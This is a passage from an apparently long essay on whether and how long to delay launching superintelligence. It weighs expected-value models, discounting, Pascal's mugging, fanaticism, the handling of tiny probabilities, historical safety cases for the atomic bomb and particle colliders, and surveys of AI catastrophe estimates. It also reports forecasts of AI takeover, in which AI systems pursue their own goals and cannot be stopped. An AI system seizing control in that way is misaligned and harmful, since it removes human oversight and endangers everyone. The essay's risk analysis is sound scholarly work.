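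The estimates so far don't count future generations. If society also values one future generation the size of today's population, the baseline figure for safety spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The lower figure implies that a purely selfish public should already want to spend heavily on safety, if Jones is even roughly right about what the money can achieve. But his assumptions about that are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them.

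Time can partly replace money in this model. If the danger is twenty years away instead of ten, the best yearly spending falls to 10.2 percent and the remaining risk falls slightly, to 0.62 percent. A delay would have a similar effect if society kept spending during the extra years.

### Can faster progress be safer?

Binder holds the background risk constant until the launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead let it depend on how advanced technology is, and their conclusion seems to count against any delay.

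Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries an extinction risk of 0.2 percent a year, and that the next stage is safe. If the dangerous stage takes 50 years, the chance of extinction is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage takes 25 years and the chance falls to about 5 percent. If progress stops, humanity stays in the dangerous stage until it goes extinct. If no later stage is ever safe, extinction is certain at any speed, so hurrying doesn't make it more likely.

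Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect a safer stage. A poor society prefers a little more consumption to a little more safety, but this preference reverses as it grows rich. Danger could therefore rise at first and fall later, as pollution has sometimes done in countries that grew rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings forward the time when society is rich enough to prefer safety.

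The effect can be modest. In one example, civilisation faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By comparison, ten years of safety research in the running example lower the risk at launch by 13 percentage points.

The two figures differ so much mainly because the first comes from a state risk and the second from a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also examine transition risks and find no general rule for them. If running two dangerous experiments at the same time is exactly as risky as running them one after the other, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If running them together is more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk, though good policy can offset this. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version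 of the paper, concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high.

Growth can stay positive during a long delay to one technology. The 2024 version of the paper concerns a change in the speed of technology as a whole, and holding back superintelligence while vaccines and clean energy advance is a different choice from stopping all progress. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, overlooked this distinction and took the paper to show that a technological pause merely prolongs exposure to danger. The conclusion of the 2024 version says that the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, and that bad policy can reverse it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise suggests that if transformative AI is near, a few years spent developing safer technologies first could be quite valuable.

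The paper gives a reason against a permanent ban. If some dangers last until better technology removes them, and only superintelligence can supply that technology, then never launching superintelligence is eventually fatal. If ordinary progress can supply the technology, the background risk falls during the delay and a longer wait is best.

### A dangerous future is worth less

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years rests on his assumption that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the launch. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument fails at this assumption. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is much less valuable when that risk is very high, because the future that people could hope to save is then shorter.

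In his simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r centuries, which is nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent a century but only four if it is 20 percent. Eliminating all of this century's risk would add the value of just one century, whatever r is.

This greatly lowers the stakes in the running example. Suppose the launch accounts for all of this century's 20 percent risk, and every later century is equally dangerous for other reasons. A year of research that cuts the launch risk to 18 percent is then worth ten extra years of human existence, compared with 20 million on Bostrom's assumptions. If each century is better than the last by a steady amount, that year of research is worth the equivalent of 50 years at today's level.

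Yet gaining ten years still takes a wait of only one year. Suppose a risk of 20 percent a century continues forever, and superintelligence does nothing to reduce it but makes life twice as good. If the launch risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a rough calculation gives a best wait of about 28 years. If superintelligence instead makes life incomparably better, the best wait is still about 21 years. The continuing risk makes the future much shorter, but this reduces both the gain and the loss from waiting, so the best date moves little.

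Thorstad's objection therefore matters more for how to spend money than for when to launch. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. Under its supporters' most favourable model, each year of life saved would cost between 12 cents and $5. Thorstad calculates that if other existential risks total 20 percent a century, the cost would be $50 to $200, which is not clearly better than the cost of about $100 at the best health charities.

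Bostrom's defenders can reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) finds the arguments for this too weak unless they appeal to AI. *Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes one part of Thorstad's case, the claim that settling other planets wouldn't make humanity safe enough. The appeal to AI is more relevant to the timing of a launch, because an aligned superintelligence might end the danger, although nobody knows whether it would.

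Uncertainty about how long humanity will survive strengthens Bostrom's argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. Even a 1 percent chance of surviving that long would justify delaying 100,000 years to reduce launch risk by one percentage point. Thorstad would have to be almost certain that the danger will never end to bring the stakes down to an ordinary size.

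### Discounting and people who may never exist

A discount rate also reduces the value of future years. Binder's model gives no value to the years before a launch, so discounting has the same effect there as extra background risk. At 1 percent a year, the best wait in the running example falls from 29 years to about seven, and at 3 percent it is best not to wait at all. But if the years before the launch count and are as good as the years after it, discounting makes the best wait slightly longer.

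Discounting future money makes sense because people can invest money now and will probably be richer later. Discounting future lives is much harder to justify. At 3 percent a year, one death today would count as much as roughly three million deaths 500 years from now. The chance that future generations never exist is a better reason to give them less weight, but the background risk already includes it.

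A deeper objection, in the spirit of the person-affecting view, is that someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. Philosophers have defended versions of this for decades, and the models give no grounds for rejecting it. But even without counting possible people, human extinction could be worse than the deaths of eight billion people, because it would also end every family and culture and leave every shared project unfinished.

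Such a person might add the two goals. Suppose she values humanity's survival exactly as much as giving everyone alive today the 1,400 extra years that Bostrom assumes. Combining his basic model with Binder's then gives a best wait of between six and seven years, starting from 20 percent. If she values survival ten times as much, the best wait is about 21 years. So even moderate concern for humanity's future lengthens the wait considerably.

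### Who pays for the wait?

At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait. Some of them might have lived for centuries if an early launch had gone well. On a purely impersonal view, their deaths are a small loss, partly because new people would take their places. Many would find this callous. The old and the sick would have to give up their only chance at a much longer life for the sake of people who may never exist, and they could reasonably say that society has stronger duties to them than to those possible people.

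At a 20 percent risk, launching early would also sacrifice an expected 1.64 billion people, including children who had no say and could have waited safely for decades. Most moral traditions treat causing those deaths as worse than failing to prevent deaths from old age, although the distinction is weaker if a government has deliberately blocked the cure.

The two views also conflict less than the gap between eight months and 29 years suggests. With a more realistic death rate, the best wait in the person-affecting model is about eight and a half years in the running example. Both views then support waiting that long, and they differ on whether to wait another twenty years. The extra wait would raise humanity's chance of a good future from about 91 to 96 percent, but roughly 1.3 billion people would die in that time.

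## Does a very small probability of catastrophe justify delay?

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so lowering the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 saves roughly 820,000 lives in expectation. About that many people die every five days. If an aligned superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, and we count only people alive today, this reduction in risk would justify a delay of up to about five days.

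To save more lives than it loses, a day's delay has to lower the risk by about 1 in 48,000, and a year's delay by about three quarters of a percentage point. In the running example, the first year of research lowers the risk from 20 to 18 percent, which is more than enough. But if the risk started at only 1 in 10,000, research that removed a tenth of it would save 82,000 expected lives in a year when 62 million people died. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, waiting that year saves more lives than it loses only if the risk starts above about 7 percent.

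A vast future population reverses this result. If humanity could otherwise expect a billion equally good years, as in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, reducing the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is worth a delay of 100,000 years. Even a reduction of one in a billion is worth a year. Many decision theorists find this troubling because the evidence about AI barely affects the answer. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, yet under this calculation either can justify a long delay if the future is big enough.

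### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a story in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is even less likely to pay that much than a smaller sum.

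Next the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at only one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected return is 100 happy days, which is more than the one the wallet is worth.

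Pascal is safe as long as he thinks the mugger is less likely to keep larger promises. He gets into trouble by naming a probability that stays the same however much the mugger promises. He also values every extra day as much as the last, without limit, and doesn't discount days far in the future. Impersonal arguments for delay usually treat future lives the same way.

Someone could make a similar demand about AI. Suppose a campaigner claims that another century of checking would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If the future would last a billion years, that reduction is worth a delay of 1,000 years, so waiting a century seems justified. If a critic replies that the true figure is one in 10 billion, the campaigner can still defend the delay just by suggesting that the future might last more than a trillion years.

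*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tells the story without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the obvious response, to stop maximising expected value when the probabilities get small enough, also has consequences that are hard to accept. In the paper's example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That looks like a good deal, so you accept. He then offers 100 years at a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10^21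 chance of working.

Each swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features.

A decision theory is reckless if it implies that any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Applied to AI, such a theory would justify a delay in which everyone now alive dies of old age, even if the delay raised humanity's chance of a good future by only one part in a trillion, provided that future was vast enough.

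Under a timid theory, a slightly lower chance of a prize is sometimes not worth accepting, no matter how much the prize grows. The natural reason would be that value has an upper limit. If the whole future is worth at most 1,000 times the lives of everyone alive today, lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 justifies at most about 13 years of delay, and lowering it by 1 in a billion justifies little more than an hour.

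A ceiling on how good an outcome can be gives answers that look sensible, but it also has strange effects. How much an extra good life adds depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, so a decision about AI could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live now in a distant galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less just because others have suffered before.

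The remaining possibility is to deny that "better than" is transitive. A government might then prefer a ten-year delay to a five-year one, and a five-year delay to none, without preferring a ten-year delay to none. That could leave it with no best plan.

Being unsure which moral theory is right does little to prevent recklessness. If a planner weights moral theories by how likely she thinks they are and maximises expected value across them, even a little confidence in a reckless theory makes her reckless, because the stakes are so much larger on that theory that it dominates the calculation.

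### Should anyone accept recklessness?

In his paper *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism, nearly the same property that Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, is worse than accepting it. One of his arguments concerns a person who prefers a sure benefit to a long shot at an enormous one. She doesn't know how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and her choice can't affect it. Under plausible assumptions, her uncertainty can still make the long shot better overall. Yet she knows that if she learned the true amount, whatever it was, she would prefer the sure benefit. So she must either study ancient India before acting or ignore a judgement she is certain she would reach.

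Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither this argument nor the one about remote regions of space and time persuasive. Each relies on a general principle that is inconsistent with fanaticism. Narrower versions of the principles can still support fanaticism, so the dispute remains open. Every consistent position has strange consequences.

Even a fanatic has no clear reason to favour delay. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any guaranteed finite payoff. If infinite payoffs are possible, the fanatic should ignore finite stakes, even billions of years, and ask whether waiting makes an infinite good more or less likely, but nobody has useful evidence about that.

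### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another old proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, since such a man doesn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself. Monton's threshold would let Pascal refuse to pay the mugger while excluding almost no serious estimates of AI risk, but Buffon's would exclude many of those estimates.

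The choice of threshold is arbitrary, and the result can depend on how people divide up a risk. Suppose each release of a new AI model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator who uses Buffon's threshold would ignore the danger every time, but over 1,000 releases the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 percent. She could judge all the releases together instead, but then she would need a rule for deciding which risks to group.

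Treating a tiny probability as exactly zero also makes a person indifferent to removing the risk, even when doing so takes almost no effort. If a laboratory could eliminate a one-in-a-quadrillion risk of extinction by pressing a button, it ought to do so, and a theory that implies there is no reason to is mistaken. Using small probabilities as tie-breakers could fix this case, but not the problem of how to divide up risks.

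The effect of a rule that ignores very small probabilities also depends on which probability it is applied to. If a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19.99 percent, the risk itself is large, but the delay has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The rule does not weaken the case for delay if the threshold applies to the risk of catastrophe. But if it applies to the reduction in risk from each decision, the rule could exclude every small safety measure, even though thousands of them together might remove most of the danger.

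According to a summary of her working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without defeating the case for giving priority to the far future. Similarly, a probability threshold can rule out arguments for delaying AI that depend on one-in-a-quadrillion chances without ruling out an argument that starts from a 5 percent chance of losing control of AI.

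### Do the chances on each side cancel?

Delay also carries small chances of vast harm. A pandemic could end humanity during the delay, or the institutions that enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. If the future is extremely valuable, either outcome would also be an enormous loss.

Very small chances of catastrophe sometimes cancel out because acting and not acting carry the same risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can strictly rule out as a cause of the world's destruction. No plausible mechanism connects the two events, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses balance. Some philosophers respond similarly to Pascal's mugger, who promises a fabulous reward in exchange for a wallet. They argue that keeping the wallet might bring an equally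 large reward from somebody else.

The dangers of launching and delaying AI don't cancel in this way, because people can describe plausible mechanisms for both and the mechanisms differ. But if humanity's long-run survival is all that matters, the size of the future doesn't affect the comparison. Whether it is a billion good years or a trillion, it multiplies both sides equally, so only the two probabilities of catastrophe matter.

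This drastically shortens the longest acceptable delay. The table shows how long a delay that lowers the risk at launch by 1 in 10,000 could last before the risk from other dangers cancelled out that reduction. This assumes that a successful launch would have ended those dangers.

| Risk of extinction from other causes | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 5 weeks |
| 0.01% a year | 1 year |
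| Natural causes only, at most 1 in 870,000 a year | 87 years |

The same reduction seemed to justify a delay of 100,000 years when lost time was the only harm from waiting. Binder's rule for when to launch favors launching even sooner. With other dangers at 0.1 percent a year and research at the pace of the running example, it favors launching once the risk falls to about 0.9 percent, and 1 in 10,000 is already far lower. At that level, waiting for more research would make sense only if the other dangers totaled less than about 1 in 95,000 a year.

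A very small probability of catastrophe usually doesn't justify much delay, even for someone who cares only about the distant future. When the probabilities on both sides are around one in a trillion, nobody can say which is larger, so a calculation can't settle the matter.

### When the argument is less reliable than the estimate

All this assumes that somebody can establish that the risk really is 1 in 10,000 or less. Ord and colleagues explain why a very low estimate may be unusable even when experts have done careful work. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving that probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

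P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, the likely explanation would be that the argument was flawed.

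A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is fairly optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Only some errors lead to retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or transcription.

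The correction hardly changes a moderate estimate. A risk of 10 percent might become 10.001 percent. It can lower extreme estimates as well as raise them. If an argument implies a 99.9 percent chance of disaster, but has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20 percent in that case, the overall probability of disaster is about 92 percent.

People can still justify some very low probability estimates. The tiny chance of winning a lottery is well understood because the mechanism is simple and lotteries have run many times. Having several independent arguments for safety also helps justify a low estimate, since all of them would have to fail for the danger to be real. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team make the case for safety while another tries to break it.

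For AI, this is a reason for a fairly short delay. Suppose a company calculates that its new system has a one in a million chance of causing extinction. Outsiders think there is a 5 percent chance that the calculation is badly flawed, in which case the risk of extinction is 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.5 percent, almost all of it from the possible flaw. An independent review that halved the chance of an undiscovered flaw would save about 20 million lives in expectation. About that many people die worldwide every four months, so the review would be worth waiting for if it took less than four months.

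### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists working on the American atomic bomb faced a question of this kind in 1942. Edward Teller asked whether an explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, it might spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance of ignition, so the number may reflect Compton's memory more than any calculation. Taken literally, his threshold would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of some 2.3 billion people.

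In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that hot air would always lose energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. But they called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They were right about the atmosphere, but eight years later weapon designers at the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a different bomb. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which the designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

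Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists who understood the stakes could still leave out something important. Suppose the atmosphere calculation had a 1 in 100 chance of a comparable flaw, and the chance of ignition was 1 in 1,000 if the calculation was flawed. The risk would have been 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

### Colliders and strangelets

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, might destroy the Earth. The collider smashes atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light. They feared that a collision could create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a panel of physicists reported that theory "firmly excluded" such a catastrophe, and that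 the empirical evidence allowed them to "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

The empirical evidence came from cosmic rays, which constantly cause similar collisions in nature. The Moon has survived these collisions for 4.5 billion years. Another group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, estimated how often cosmic rays would create strangelets in space and how often those strangelets would destroy stars. Astronomers see far fewer exploding stars than a high rate of strangelet production would imply, so the group put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year of operation.

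The physicist Adrian Kent thought people had accepted this figure too readily. In Kent (2004), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he multiplied the bounds by the number of people at risk. Over ten years of operation, the limit from Dar and colleagues allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the panel's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000. Kent accepted that the true risk could be far lower, but a bound only rules out risks above it. He argued that a limit consistent with ordinary radiation-safety policy would be around 10^-15 a year.

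Kent's objection takes the bounds at face value, but Ord and colleagues doubt that anyone should. The estimate from Dar and colleagues needs about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it reports. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* notes that scientists normally dismiss a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being right, but that for a global catastrophe even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high.

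The safety case for RHIC relied on a faulty argument. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this using the rate at which planets form, and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

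Physicists gave better arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, where the main fear was a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black hole would evaporate. They argued that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge and so be detectable in cosmic-ray collisions, and that a stable, neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would already have destroyed stars astronomers can see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40.

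The chance that all those arguments are wrong is small, but surely much larger than 10^-40. Ord and colleagues calculate that if the safety case had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent to keep expected deaths below 1,000. In 2008 they saw no basis for such a number. Their view seems too pessimistic, because most errors about black holes would not mean that the Earth gets destroyed, but they are right that somebody should have made that argument.

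AI developers have much weaker grounds for estimating risk than the collider physicists had. No natural evidence about superintelligence is comparable to the Moon's survival, and no theory of similar quality can be used to predict how such a system would behave. A safety case that put the risk at one in a million would therefore deserve very little trust. Waiting also has different consequences, since postponing an aligned superintelligence could mean losing 62 million lives a year, rather than just delaying some knowledge of physics.

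### Is the risk from AI small at all?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is hardly relevant as an objection to taking AI risk seriously, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Most published estimates are indeed far from tiny, although they vary enormously.

The largest expert survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was conducted in autumn 2023. It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. The survey asked 1,321 respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a similarly severe and permanent way. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

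The Forecasting Research Institute also held a tournament in 2022, described by Hadshar, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13 percent, while the AI experts' median was 12 percent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

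The Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths on that scale again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave such an AI catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10 percent chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The panel also includes people who are not AI researchers. An earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), drew on 277 experts, of whom 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

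The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Christiano's recent statements are far more alarming. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control very soon. In November he opened a lecture in Toronto by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and nobody can stop them.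 He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die, but he doesn't equate takeover with extinction.

A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year on the current path at about one in three, and he thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of controlling it. One third times one half is about 17 percent, so his figures are roughly consistent. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen.

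| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Experts in the same tournament, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, with slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% |
| Sceptical and concerned groups | Existential catastrophe, by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
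| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years at full speed | About 50% |

### Why the estimates differ

People who estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe were answering different questions. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might leave the rest able to recover, while a takeover could be permanent even if few people died. The periods their estimates covered ranged from one year to all of the future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from 10 to 99.9 percent and warns that many of them specify no period and that "doom" can mean several things.

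The wording of a question also affects the answers more than it should. Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for all the ways AI could cause such a disaster, even though one of those ways can't be more probable than all of them together. When a third group considered only the next 100 years, the median was 5 percent, the same as with no time limit. Ordinary survey respondents' answers can vary far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether the question showed examples of very unlikely events.

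*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median listener at a public event at Harvard put the risk at between 40 and 60 percent before it began. AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent on a similar question, though the Harvard listeners also had to imagine unimpeded development. People who worry about AI are also more likely to attend such an event.

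Experts in AI may not be experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Respondents to Grace's survey who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates. They may have learned something the others missed, or studied the subject because they were already worried.

Track records haven't settled whether superforecasters or experts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had an answer by mid-2025. Being good at three-year forecasts is also weak evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened.

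The researchers in Grace's survey underestimated the speed of progress in at least one field. They expected AI to need about 22 years before it could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, Constantin reports, OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The experts on the institute's panel put the risk five times as high in the rapid scenario, though faster progress doesn't prove that AI is more dangerous. Grace's respondents might therefore have given a median higher than 5 percent in 2023 if they had expected progress to be this fast.

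Forecasts also include guesses about what people will do. Someone may give a low figure because she expects governments to slow AI down in time, so it would be a mistake to cite her forecast as a reason not to slow it down. Christiano gave even odds on the assumption that development continues at full speed, and he hopes the real risk is lower because governments will intervene. A decision about delay should compare the risk with the delay to the risk without it, but none of these surveys asked for both.

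### How much the disagreement matters

The sceptics' estimate of a 0.12 percent chance of catastrophe would justify little delay. Removing all of that risk would save about 10 million expected lives, about as many people as die worldwide in two months. With the same estimate, a planner who cared only about long-run survival, and thought other dangers added a 0.1 percent risk each year, would also launch at once. If she accepted the concerned group's estimate of 20 percent, she would wait 29 years. The two groups' estimates could therefore lead them to opposite policies even if they agreed completely about Pascal's mugging.

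The median and mean estimates in the survey of AI researchers fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, it saves 41 million expected lives at the median of 5 percent, fewer than the 62 million people who die in that time. At the mean of 16.2 percent, it saves about 133 million. Someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability and the median ignores how high the highest answers are. But a few careless answers of 90 percent would raise the mean a lot, so it isn't clearly the better number.

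Christiano's estimate for the coming year is large enough that its exact value matters less. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, a delay that cut its probability from 10 to 5 percent would save about 205 million lives in expectation. That is about as many people as die worldwide in three years and four months.

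## Should a precautionary rule replace expected value?

Estimates of the risk from AI differ so widely that some philosophers and lawyers conclude expected value is the wrong tool for this decision. It requires a probability that nobody has, so they propose precautionary rules that work without one.

The size of the possible loss is another reason to doubt expected value. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses and will survive a few fires. If humanity fails at a first critical try, no later success can make up for it. Defenders of expected value reply that people make many different decisions, and that those who follow averages will do better over all of them, but this is good advice only if no single loss prevents them from making later decisions.

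### When nobody knows the odds

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

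Economists such as Milton Friedman denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, for instance about cars and strange noises, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

An old way around the problem is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how one lists them. If the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent. Splitting catastrophe into an AI takeover and a plague designed with AI raises that risk to 67 percent.

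People can often agree on a range for the risk, and that may be enough to decide whether to launch. Suppose everyone accepts that the risk at launch is between 1 and 50 percent and that research removes a tenth of it each year. A planner who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, and who sees a 0.1 percent yearly risk from other dangers, should not launch today, because under Binder's rule the risk must first fall to about 0.9 percent, which is below the whole range. A planner who counts only the lives of existing people needs a better estimate, because her break-even point of about 7 percent lies inside the range. Both planners also need to know how fast research reduces the risk, which is no easier to estimate than the risk itself.

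### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin is the best-known rule for choosing without probabilities. Under it, you choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks much wiser.

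As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, accepted that it suits only special circumstances. Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He would apply maximin when:

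- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rules out could end in ways they cannot accept;
- the threats are realistic and not merely imaginable.

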